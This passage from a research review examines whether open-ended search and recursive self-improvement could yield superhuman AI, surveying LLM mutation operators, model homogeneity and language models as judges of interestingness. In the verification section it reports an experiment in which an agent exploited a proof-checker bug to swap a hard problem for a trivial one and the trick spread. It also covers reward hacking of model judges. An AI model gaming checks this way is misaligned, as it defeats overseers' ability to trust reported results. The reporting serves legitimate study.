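Genewein and colleagues don't rank the four pathways. They expect progress on several at once, with gains on one helping the others. They discuss parts of open-ended search under recursive improvement, rather than treating it as a separate pathway. They cite POET as an example of the weak improvement loops that already exist, and programs such as FunSearch as examples of AI finding algorithms beyond its training data. They leave open whether scaling up open-ended search and self-improvement would be enough for superintelligence.

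Their scaling pathway could also lead to superintelligence without any single superhuman mind. Millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, could plausibly outperform any human organisation. This weakens the argument for special search methods, but not necessarily the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended. If those systems did research and kept a shared record of their results, together they might well meet the definition of open-endedness.

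### The ceiling of human data

Hopes for open-ended search rest on language models having absorbed human taste, but critics think that taste will limit the search. A model that edits programs the way people do will rarely propose anything truly strange, and a similar model judging the results may discard the few that are. For example, a judge trained only on the physics of 1850 would probably have rejected the idea that moving clocks run slow.

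Genewein and colleagues discuss a more general version called the abstraction barrier, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already extracted from the world and expressed in symbols. They can combine these concepts faster than any person, but may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. On this view, rapidly rising benchmark scores reflect mastery of what humans already know, and progress could slow sharply beyond that.

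Repetition could make the problem worse. Salvaggio compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that the tasks it chooses will grow more alike unless something adds variety. Agents that work in groups today are often copies of one model, so running more of them may add little variety. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse.

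The best reply relies on filtering. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and still beat earlier versions of AlphaGo, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. In systems of this kind, a neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead and finds better ones, and the network trains on the search's results. The improved network then guides the next search. Program search can also go beyond the data it started with. The model only occasionally has to propose an unfamiliar change. If that change makes the program faster, a speed test will select it whether or not anyone would have found it appealing, and later changes can build on it. This reply works only when changes are selected by their actual results, because relying on a model's opinion of those results would reintroduce the preference for familiar ideas.

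The second reply is that people also inherit most of their ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in human abilities to cultural evolution, the accumulation of textbooks, tools and scientific results that save later generations from repeating the work. An archive likewise lets a machine build on earlier results. No person went straight from the science before Newton to general relativity, which took more than two centuries of intermediate discoveries. The thought experiment would require a model to do this alone, from a fixed library. It mainly supports what Hughes and colleagues already believe, that fixed data is not enough.

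But people also had direct contact with the world and could form concepts by watching things fall or building instruments. Genewein and colleagues think AI may also have to derive new concepts from raw sensor data and test them against physical reality. This would limit the speed of the search even if nothing limited how far it could eventually get, because chemical reactions and the growth of organisms take the same time however fast the computer is.

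### Knowing whether a change is an improvement

The other half of the objection is about verification. Its main advocate in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a Der Spiegel article, is Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who defended a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and said in June that he was about to join OpenAI. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," he says. Yang points out that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Without that judgement, he thinks an open-ended algorithm may stop after its first loop.

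Even a fairly good judge may not be enough. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposed changes are real improvements, and the judge accepts 90% of the improvements and 10% of the other changes. It accepts 45 good changes and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the changes added to the archive are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 are real improvements, the share of mistakes rises to 92%. A judge that is useful early on can therefore become useless as improvements get rarer, even if its accuracy stays the same. Testing the accepted changes again would help only if the second test doesn't make the same errors as the first.

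More than 20 years ago, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme solution: a machine that changes its own code only after proving mathematically that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are very hard to construct, so practical systems use tests instead, and a powerful search can exploit flaws in those tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which Genewein and colleagues take as a sign that AI could help monitor AI.

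Clune is more optimistic than Yang. He tells Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle to recursive self-improvement and only need refining. He compares the field to AI image generation a decade ago, shortly before it improved dramatically, and puts the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. The comparison with images is limited, because anyone can see at a glance whether a picture looks real.

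In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues apply the verification argument to research. They argue that success at tasks with a clear score may not carry over to open-ended research, where researchers often can't tell for a long time whether a project is working and have to decide when to persist, backtrack or try something unconventional. They found agents poor at these decisions in two trials, and the original researchers rejected the agents' papers in both. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative and acknowledge that they are already known for their views on superintelligence.

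They also argue that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research becomes only about nine times faster. If it speeds up only half of the work, the gain is just under twofold. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, still allows a substantial early speed-up. Salvaggio cites an uncertain estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. AI as Normal Technology also accepts that poor open-ended research may not block recursive self-improvement, because AI might get far enough by improving only what it can measure. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it will.

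Verification is just as much a problem for critics who think stronger models will suffice, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also needs a trustworthy check. Salvaggio argues that progress in code and mathematics need not extend to other abilities. If it does, developers may never need a machine judge of what is interesting, but otherwise they will need some other way to recognise progress, whether or not they use an archive.

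### The factual questions

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can at least partly answer:

- Do language models keep producing new variations over a long search, or do they return to the same familiar ideas?
- Can a model recognise a valuable idea that people would not yet find interesting?
- With the same model and budget, does evolutionary search find better solutions than simply asking many times?
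- Can a system keep inventing tasks that teach it something useful outside those tasks?
- When a system improves its own code, does it also get better at making the next improvement?
- How much of research can AI do when no score shows whether it is succeeding?

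## Whether language models keep producing new variations

Lehman and colleagues replaced random mutation with a language model trained on code edits from sites such as GitHub. Each edit consists of a diff, which lists the lines the programmer removed and added, and a commit message, a short note on the edit's purpose. They trained the model to predict the diff from a file and a commit message. Only errors in the diff counted, which encouraged the model to learn how people edit code rather than memorise the files.

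In their method, Evolution through Large Models, the search gives this model a stored program and an invented commit message. The programs in the main experiment build walking robots with a function called make_walker, and the search picks one of three messages at random:

| Commit message | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Changed make_walker function." | 40% |
| "Changed parameters in make_walker function." | 30% |
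| "Small change to make_walker function." | 30% |

These messages hint at the size or kind of change without stating a goal, and the model generates a specific edit based on what it has learned about plausible edits. An evaluator then tests the new program, which competes for a cell in a MAP-Elites grid. The next program to mutate comes from the same grid. Because the mutation operator is a trained model, researchers can train it further on the edits that produced programs kept in the grid.

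### Repairing five bugs in one step

The repair test with the four-input program, 4-Parity, shows why the language model is so much better than random mutation at some edits. Four of the five bugs each misname one input, and the fifth is the division by three. Each attempt was a single mutation. The random operator was restricted to swapping one element of the program for another, which gave it the best chance against bugs of this kind. Its success rate still fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The language model, which had only 300 million parameters, did worse only when the fifth bug was added, and it still sometimes fixed all five.

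Suppose a Python program has four wrong names and a wrong divisor. If a random operator has a 1 in 100 chance of making each correct edit, independently of the others, its chance of making all five at once is 1 in 10 billion. If a language model corrects all four names together in one attempt out of 10, and the divisor in one attempt out of 10, it repairs the whole program about once in 100 attempts. Storing partial repairs would not help the random operator much, because a Python program with even one undefined name crashes, so three corrected names score no better than none.

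Unlike the random operator, the model could use the commit message "Fixed bugs" and a comment explaining what the program should return. Language models have the advantage of being able to read such comments, but repairing a program with a known purpose is easier than finding a new one. In a second test, the bugs changed two plus signs in a quadratic formula to minus signs, and the comment didn't make clear which signs were right. Adding the second bug didn't reduce the model's success rate there either. Both tests measure a single step, so they don't show what happens after thousands of steps.

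### Robots outside the training data

For a longer test, Lehman and colleagues used Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs that stretch and contract. Each evolved Python program outputs one robot design, scored by how far the robot travels over flat ground in a fixed time. The grid sorted robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells (12 × 12 × 12). Each run started from one crude hand-written program and tested 1,024,000 mutations. The model had seen no Sodarace programs in training.

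Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Runs that started from a simple square robot were slower, because heavy robots need many connected squares and the program first needed loops or functions that call each other. Training the language model further on successful edits filled more cells, produced better robots and raised the share of edits that ran at all. Early trials of a second round of this training showed diminishing returns.

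These results show that a language model can drive a long search in a domain that is unfamiliar but not entirely foreign to it. The model did better when its programs assembled the robots through an ordinary-looking Python class than when they filled in a bare data structure. The experiment compared the model only with its own retrained version, so it doesn't show how well random mutation would have done with a million tests. One of the best designs depended on luck. A wheel that evolved in an early run later did very well on bumpy ground, but it never reappeared in the runs used for the final results.

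Lehman and colleagues wanted to do more than fill the grid. They think open-ended invention needs agents whose inventions others can respond to, as the door made the key useful and the key led to the lock pick. Such an agent has to invent something suited to its surroundings. They tried to build one by adding two more stages of training.

In one study, researchers trained new language models on up to 280,000 evolved programs that define robots. Samples from these models were about as good and as varied as samples from the training data. One version also predicted the robots' scores, but for robots descended from a starting program outside its training data, its predictions were almost unrelated to the real scores, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

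In the last stage, reinforcement learning taught the models to design a robot for the terrain in front of them, such as a tunnel or a wall. The models learned to produce a different robot for each terrain, and each robot did well on its own terrain and failed on the others. But the training was brittle and sometimes broke down, and the robots were not always much better than the best of 1,024 designs sampled before this stage. In early trials, the models had also tended to settle on one robot for several terrains, which the researchers avoided by choosing terrains that no single robot could handle. No robot changed the world for the next one, so the plan illustrated by the door and the key was not carried out.

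### Crossover from a few examples

A language model can also vary artifacts without any training on edits. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) list a few parent artifacts in a prompt, let the model continue the list, and use what it writes as the offspring. The prompt needs no instruction to make changes, because a model trained to predict text tends to continue a pattern. Evolutionary researchers call an operator with several parents crossover, and this one works on anything that people can write as text, including equations, sentences and code.

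The simplest test used strings of six zeros and ones. Given three parent strings, the model reliably produced valid new ones. It produced the most new strings with four parents, because with five it more often copied a parent exactly. Offspring also resembled their parents, which evolution requires. On the easy problem of evolving a string of ten ones, the method succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while a conventional operator succeeded in all 20.

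A harder test was to find a short formula that fits 5,300 data points. The model had been trained on scientific papers full of equations, and each prompt contained seven earlier formulas. The final formulas were about as good as those from a standard program for this task, while a general model of similar size did worse. Variety can shrink and later return during a run. One run settled fairly quickly on a basic form of equation and mostly tuned the numbers in it. It then found substantial improvements around generation 3,000, after it seemed to have finished.

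### Three hundred mutations without selection

In all these searches, selection decides which changes survive, so it is hard to tell what the model itself contributes. *Mutation Without Variation*, by Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), removes selection. A model mutates a program, then mutates the result, and so on for 300 steps. Every valid program becomes the next starting point, however useless it is, and the model retries after writing an invalid one.

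The programs control an agent on a grid and are written in a small language with conditions, loops, four kinds of sensor test and a handful of actions. Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and skeletons each chain visited. A skeleton is a program's structure without the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" share the skeleton "if [test], [action], otherwise [action]".

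In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 150 chains of mutations, one for each combination of 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 program structures, or skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in each of those chains returned to a skeleton it had already visited. In most chains, the model found few new programs after the first 50 to 100 steps. In one, it ended up alternating between two programs.

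The comparison was classical subtree mutation, which picks a random part of the program and replaces it with randomly generated code. These are the average counts over 300 steps, with 30 chains for each of four instructions:

| Mutation operator | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
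| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

The small language allows many more structures than most chains found. However, the best instruction matched random mutation, and it differs from the others mainly in calling for exploration. Nineteen of the 50 instructions call for small, slight, minor, subtle or incremental changes, and a model that follows such an instruction will naturally leave the structure unchanged. Subtree mutation, by contrast, can replace most of a program at once.

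The wording of the instruction doesn't fully explain how many skeletons the chains found. Chains given the instruction "Produce a modified program that differs from the original" found only two to six, even though it doesn't specify the size of the change. Of two instructions that both asked for structural change, one led to about 50 skeletons and the other to four to seven.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven models or settings with four instructions each. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons, well above random mutation. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The ranking is tentative because they ran only one chain for each combination, and the models were either small or from 2025. Their results fit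 the claim that convergence is the usual outcome but some models and instructions avoid it. This is slightly weaker than their own description of convergence as a robust property of language-model mutation in this setting.

The design also gives the model no way to avoid repeating earlier programs, because each prompt contains only the current one. A real search usually keeps an archive, starts from many different parent programs and discards those that perform badly. AlphaEvolve and similar systems also judge programs by what they do. This experiment looked only at how programs were written, even though two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently.

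The experiment shows that variety often has to come from somewhere other than the model's default behaviour, and that a fluent model can stop exploring without producing any obvious errors. It does not show that random mutation is better at finding anything useful, because random mutation can produce different code forever without producing any worth keeping.

### Whether different models have the same ideas

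Adding a second model can increase variety, but only if the models tend to propose different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that they often don't. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, repeating each request 50 times, and report detailed results for 25 models. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings and wording had a similarity close to 1.

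In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not add much diversity if their training overlaps.

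How alarming these numbers are depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper calls that comparison only a reference for the scale.

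Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. In answers from 43 other models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figure was 90.2%. Metaphors about time were among the least varied across 12 topics, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither paper has a usable sample of human answers, so the models may be no more predictable than people.

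Even if a model reproduces human habits perfectly, an open-ended search that asks it the same thing thousands of times will mostly get the habitual answer. But these results come from single answers to chat requests, with no parent program in the prompt and no score to improve. They show that different models can strongly favour the same answers, but not how often this happens when models edit code.

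### Convergence under selection

A search with selection can also converge, and the model may not be the cause. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. Each new warrior trains against all the earlier ones, so the challenge keeps growing. Across independent runs, the warriors became more robust in general and more alike in behaviour.

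Gurkan and colleagues report that separate runs produced warriors with different code but similar behavior. Biology has many such cases, including sharks and dolphins, which had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both have to swim fast. If a few strategies beat almost everything in Core War, any good search will eventually find them, no matter what mutates the programs.

Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide a model's tendency to repeat structures without removing it. Or selection and stored opponents may actually have kept the code varied. The two experiments used different programming languages and prompts, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a search that keeps finding the same winning behaviour has stopped being open-ended in the sense that matters, even if its code keeps changing.

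### Remedies

An archive helps by changing which program is mutated next. Suppose an archive holds 100 programs, of which 91 share one skeleton and nine have skeletons of their own. A search that picks a program at random will start from the common skeleton 91% of the time. If it first picks a skeleton at random and then a program with that skeleton, the share falls to 10%. Evolution through Large Models already protected rare programs in this way, because MAP-Elites gives every occupied cell the same chance of being picked. But an archive protects only the features that define its cells, and it can't store a program that the model never writes. If the model turns every unusual parent back into the usual form, better sampling won't help for long.

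The search can also reject near-duplicates, as Gurkan and colleagues report that Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve does. If 93% of proposals repeat a known structure, the model must generate about 14 proposals on average to produce a new one. This is reasonable when generating a proposal takes seconds and evaluating it takes an hour, because the search can reject duplicates before testing them. It is no longer worthwhile when nearly every proposal is a duplicate. Strict rejection can also discard useful proposals, since changing a single number in a familiar program is sometimes the improvement needed.

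Mixing models helps to the extent that their most common answers differ. Suppose three models each give one answer 80% of the time and scatter the rest. If those three answers differ, each makes up about 27% of an equal mixture. If they are the same, that answer still makes up 80%. The results on metaphors suggest that models often share their most common answer, at least for some requests. In the mutation chains, one model found more than 200 times as many skeletons as another, so a developer may gain more from picking the right model than from using several.

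Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it had a large effect on the form of programs in the mutation chains, but it is hard to predict which wording will work. With the smallest starting program, five prompts asking for slight or minor changes each produced only four programs in 300 steps, while one asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. Gurkan and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a prompt on a few chains without selection before using it in a search.

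Prompts may also change the wording of answers more than their ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers varied much more by the study's numerical measures. The share of the most common idea also fell, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The new prompts also produced more answers that the model could not classify, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

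Retraining can more permanently change what the model tends to produce. Jiang and colleagues favour addressing the lack of variety during training so that users don't have to arrange for variety themselves, although Schaeffer and colleagues object that they never tested such a solution. Lehman and colleagues did test retraining, and their retrained mutator filled more of the grid. They trained it on edits that had either reached an empty cell or improved on an existing robot, so novelty counted as success. A model trained only on the highest-scoring edits could instead learn to repeat what worked before. Lehman and colleagues suggest retraining continually on recent successes because the most useful kinds of edit change during a search, but they tried only one full round.

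### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run the same long search with four mutation operators: a language model with a fixed prompt, the same model with the remedies above, a conventional random operator, and a mixture that uses the model for most mutations and the random operator for the rest. All four runs would need the same evaluator, archive, selection rule and total compute, counting the compute spent on rejected proposals. Repeating the runs without selection would show how much of any convergence comes from the mutation operator.

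The main measure should be the number of new, working behaviours a search finds late in the run. New text is too easy to produce to be a good measure, and early discoveries mostly reflect how quickly a search finds the obvious behaviours. The domain should be too large for any of the searches to exhaust, and the programs should be in an ordinary language such as Python, which models know much better than a small invented one.

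If the fixed model levels off while the mixture keeps finding working behaviours, the model's habits are limiting the search. If the version with remedies keeps up with the mixture, the habits are real but manageable. If all four level off at the same behaviours, the cause is more likely the domain or the evaluator, and a better mutation operator won't help much.

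## Whether models can judge what is interesting

A search with plenty of variety still has to choose which results to build on. When the results are practice tasks, an older measure called learning progress helps with this choice. It tracks how fast an agent's success rate on each task is changing and favours the tasks where it is changing most, so the agent spends little time on tasks that are too easy or still impossible. But learning progress doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to rearrange silverware in slightly new ways. To avoid this, *OMNI* asks a language model which tasks a person would find interesting.

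### Choosing what to practise

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning and repeats four steps:

1. It tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one of which lags behind the other. The gap between them, after some adjustment, is the learning progress. A falling success rate counts too, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. It gives tasks with more learning progress a higher weight.
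3. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. The prompt describes the environment and includes a few examples of such choices.
4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then picks practice tasks at random in proportion to the weights.

In a set of ten tasks with equal learning progress, nine might be variants of "collect wood" that ask for different amounts, and the tenth might be "make a pickaxe". Learning progress alone would give the pickaxe a tenth of the practice. If the language model keeps the pickaxe and one wood task, each has a weight of 1, and the other eight have a combined weight of 0.008. The pickaxe then gets 1/2.008 of the practice, or just under half.

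Zhang and colleagues first tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring tasks and 1,023 that the agent always failed. Each boring task repeated an interesting one two to ten times. They also used 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row in a small grid of rooms. The table gives the median of ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

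| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks learned | Crafter, all tasks learned | BabyAI, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 8 |

With the language model, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood has already learned much of what it needs to collect five.

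These results depend on which tasks count as boring. Zhang and colleagues designed both the boring tasks and the oracle they compared the language model against. The agent did about equally well with the model as with the oracle. In further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks or rewordings of them, such as "gather wood", and OMNI still did better than the alternatives. So a language model can recognise near-duplicates, and skipping them helps. But these tests hardly required the model to judge which of two truly new skills is worth learning, which is much harder.

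In a third domain, a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned more tasks this way than when tasks were generated at random. However, most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the gain may have come from GPT-4 choosing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC, the model writes whole environments as code.

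### Rating stories and poems

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used language models to judge writing, whose quality is hard to measure with a program. They kept the MAP-Elites grid but replaced its measures with questions to a language model. In one task, a language model reads a few stored stories about a spy and a politician and writes a new one. A second model is asked whether the new story is a high-quality story on the topic, and the score depends on how probable "yes" is compared with "no". The answer to another question, such as whether the story is a romance or a horror story, places it in one of 20 cells.

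This method beat four simpler ones on both opinion pieces and stories, according to the model's own scores. When GPT-4 both wrote and rated poems, the method scored 130 for quality and variety combined, while asking GPT-4 for 200 random poems scored 76.

The human ratings were much closer. Six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, rated opinion pieces and stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Texts from the new method averaged 3.90, while those from a fixed prompt with no search averaged 4.13. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the new method scored 0.772 and the fixed prompt 0.767. Each method had only 15 texts, with two ratings per text, so the result is best read as a tie.

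The model was more reliable at telling kinds of text apart. It agreed with a human annotator on the category of 73% of the texts, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. But its labels reflect only what the question covers. When Bradley and colleagues sorted the stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many neglected the other character.

### Searching for artificial life

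Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, present ASAL, a system that searches for simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and similar things get similar numbers. ASAL can look for a simulation that matches a phrase such as "a caterpillar", for a collection of simulations that look different from one another, or for a single simulation that keeps changing. In the last case, it compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same run and looks for the simulation with the lowest average:

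average over T of [ highest similarity between image T and any earlier image ]

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, which is known for producing complex patterns from simple rules. The Game of Life came in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but up to about 13,000 rules could have scored higher, and Kumar and colleagues report no study in which people rated whether those rules are more interesting. They support their claim that CLIP captures human ideas of variety better than a pixel comparison by looking at the resulting pictures.

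ASAL measures novelty by approximating what looks different to people. This makes it a much better novelty search, but a simulation can keep looking different without being interesting.

### How closely models agree with people

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with some college mathematics to rate how interesting they found 18 competition problems, and had 12 language models rate the same problems. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages. The ratings of one half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with the participants about as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

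Models and people differed in ways that the averages don't show. The reasoning models' ratings of interest rose almost in step with a problem's difficulty, whereas people treated the two as much more separate. Most models also failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion, although a pool of four models came close. The spread matters for a search because a problem that half the raters love and half find dull can have the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre, but only the first is likely to attract people to work on it.

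Agreement was much weaker on problems that language models had written. Thirty new participants rated these, and even the best model's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.34, a result that explains about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. Models that had agreed well with people on human-written problems did no better here than the others. Some of the drop may come from the choice of problems. The first set included "What is 28 + 13?", which any judge should find dull, while every problem in the second set was an attempt to be interesting. But a search mostly has to choose among model-written artifacts that all look promising, which is similarly difficult.

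Models and experts can even have opposite preferences. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the research question behind each of a set of well-cited computer science papers. GPT-5.5 read the earlier work that each paper built on and proposed five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two models then judged whether the best of the five or the published question was less obvious. One expert chose the published question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%.

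The next table shows how often each pair of judges gave the same verdict, counting ties as a third verdict. The last column shows the agreement expected if each judge's overall preferences were spread randomly across the 50 cases.

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 60% | 49% |
| Two models | 52% | 47% |
| First expert and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| First expert and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
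| Second expert and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Second expert and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

The models agreed with the experts barely more often than chance. The experts didn't agree with each other very well either. With only 50 cases, the small gaps in the table are uncertain, but the opposite overall preferences are more certain.

Chance can also inflate agreement between people and models. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), they agreed about nearly every image, but both called nearly every image interesting, so they would have agreed on most images even if their judgments were unrelated.

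Experts can agree more often about novelty when they work from the same evidence. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two co-authors judged the novelty of 51 ideas using only a shared set of relevant papers and disagreed on eight. In four of those cases, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. Judging novelty therefore depends partly on finding and reading the right earlier work, which a model can do without taste. But better reading won't settle whether a new idea is worth pursuing.

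### What happens when a search pleases its judge

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's judgments can change with the order of the items, cues of authority, and whether it scores items singly or in pairs. A search can turn the order effect into a systematic error. If the prompt always shows the stored artifact first, and the judge favours the first item in every close comparison, new artifacts lose all of those comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders and counting contradictory answers as ties removes this error but doubles the number of model calls.

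The way questions are presented can greatly affect how models judge them. When Gemini and DeepSeek scored each research question separately, both scored GPT-5.5's best question above the published one in 27% of cases. When they compared the questions side by side, this rose to 49%.

Model judges are also suspected of favoring longer text and their own writing. Favoring their own writing doesn't explain the results of Sinhahajari and colleagues, because Gemini and DeepSeek each preferred GPT-5.5's questions to their own. A general preference for machine-written questions would fit the results better. A preference for length is easy to test by having the judge rate a short and a long version of the same idea.

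Any of these faults gets worse when a search selects for it. Suppose one story in 100 contains a phrase that the judge overrates. A check on the first generation would find the judge right about the other 99. But if the search copies stories with the phrase twice as often as the rest, the ratio of stories with it to stories without it grows from 1 to 99 in the first generation to 1,024 to 99 after ten more, and 91% of the stories then contain the phrase.

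Bradley and colleagues found signs of what they call reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Human and model ratings rose together over most of the range, but for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1, the model's score no longer tracked human opinion. Reward hacking was more obvious when they replaced the questions with a similarity measure like ASAL's. The highest-scoring texts then nearly repeated the phrase they were supposed to match, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

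A search that optimised only for the model's rating also produced texts that people rated at 3.53, well below the 4.13 for the fixed prompt. Over-optimisation may not be the reason, because shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt lowered its rating to 3.50 without any search.

Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different judges, in the hope that they won't share blind spots. Gemini and DeepSeek did share one, since both favoured GPT-5.5's questions. Asking judges about specific faults may work better. The experts had complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and tied to a single source. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how closely the questions were tied to a single source, from 0 (least) to 3 (most), it gave the published questions 0.47 and GPT-5.5's 1.35. Gemini could detect this fault once somebody had identified it, but in a long search people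 would have to keep identifying new ones.

### Three standards

"Interesting" can mean what people find interesting now, what they would value if they learned more, or what turns out to be a useful stepping stone. An idea can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano called square roots of negative numbers useless, but later mathematicians valued them, and engineers now use them to analyse electrical circuits.

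Mishra and colleagues measured the first standard, as did the expert comparison of research questions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closer to the second. It defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which it measures by citations. Citations reflect what researchers came to use, but they also depend on fashion and the size of the field.

The third standard is the hardest to measure. Some researchers test whether a model can predict which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests how well models and panels of five experts predict which of two ideas will do better on benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for the same task, so that researchers can try the stronger ideas first. Such predictions are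 valuable when experiments are expensive, but they favor ideas that succeed immediately. In the earlier grid of walking robots, the fastest robot descended from the slow robot with thin legs, which would have lost every such comparison.

Open-ended search needs the third standard most. The first is useful mainly for filtering out static and trivial repeats with little compute. The second matters if the results are meant to be good for people, but a search can make a lot of progress through artifacts that nobody would admire.

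An archive makes the third standard measurable, because it can record which artifacts descend from which. Researchers could have a model rate every artifact when it enters the archive, and later check whether the highly rated ones have better descendants than others that performed equally well at the time. The search would have to choose parents without using the ratings. Otherwise highly rated artifacts would get more chances to have descendants, and that alone would make the ratings look accurate. The claim that models have absorbed a human sense of interestingness has some support, but the claim that this sense picks out good stepping stones is still largely untested, because none of the studies above made this comparison.

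### Whether human taste guides the search or limits it

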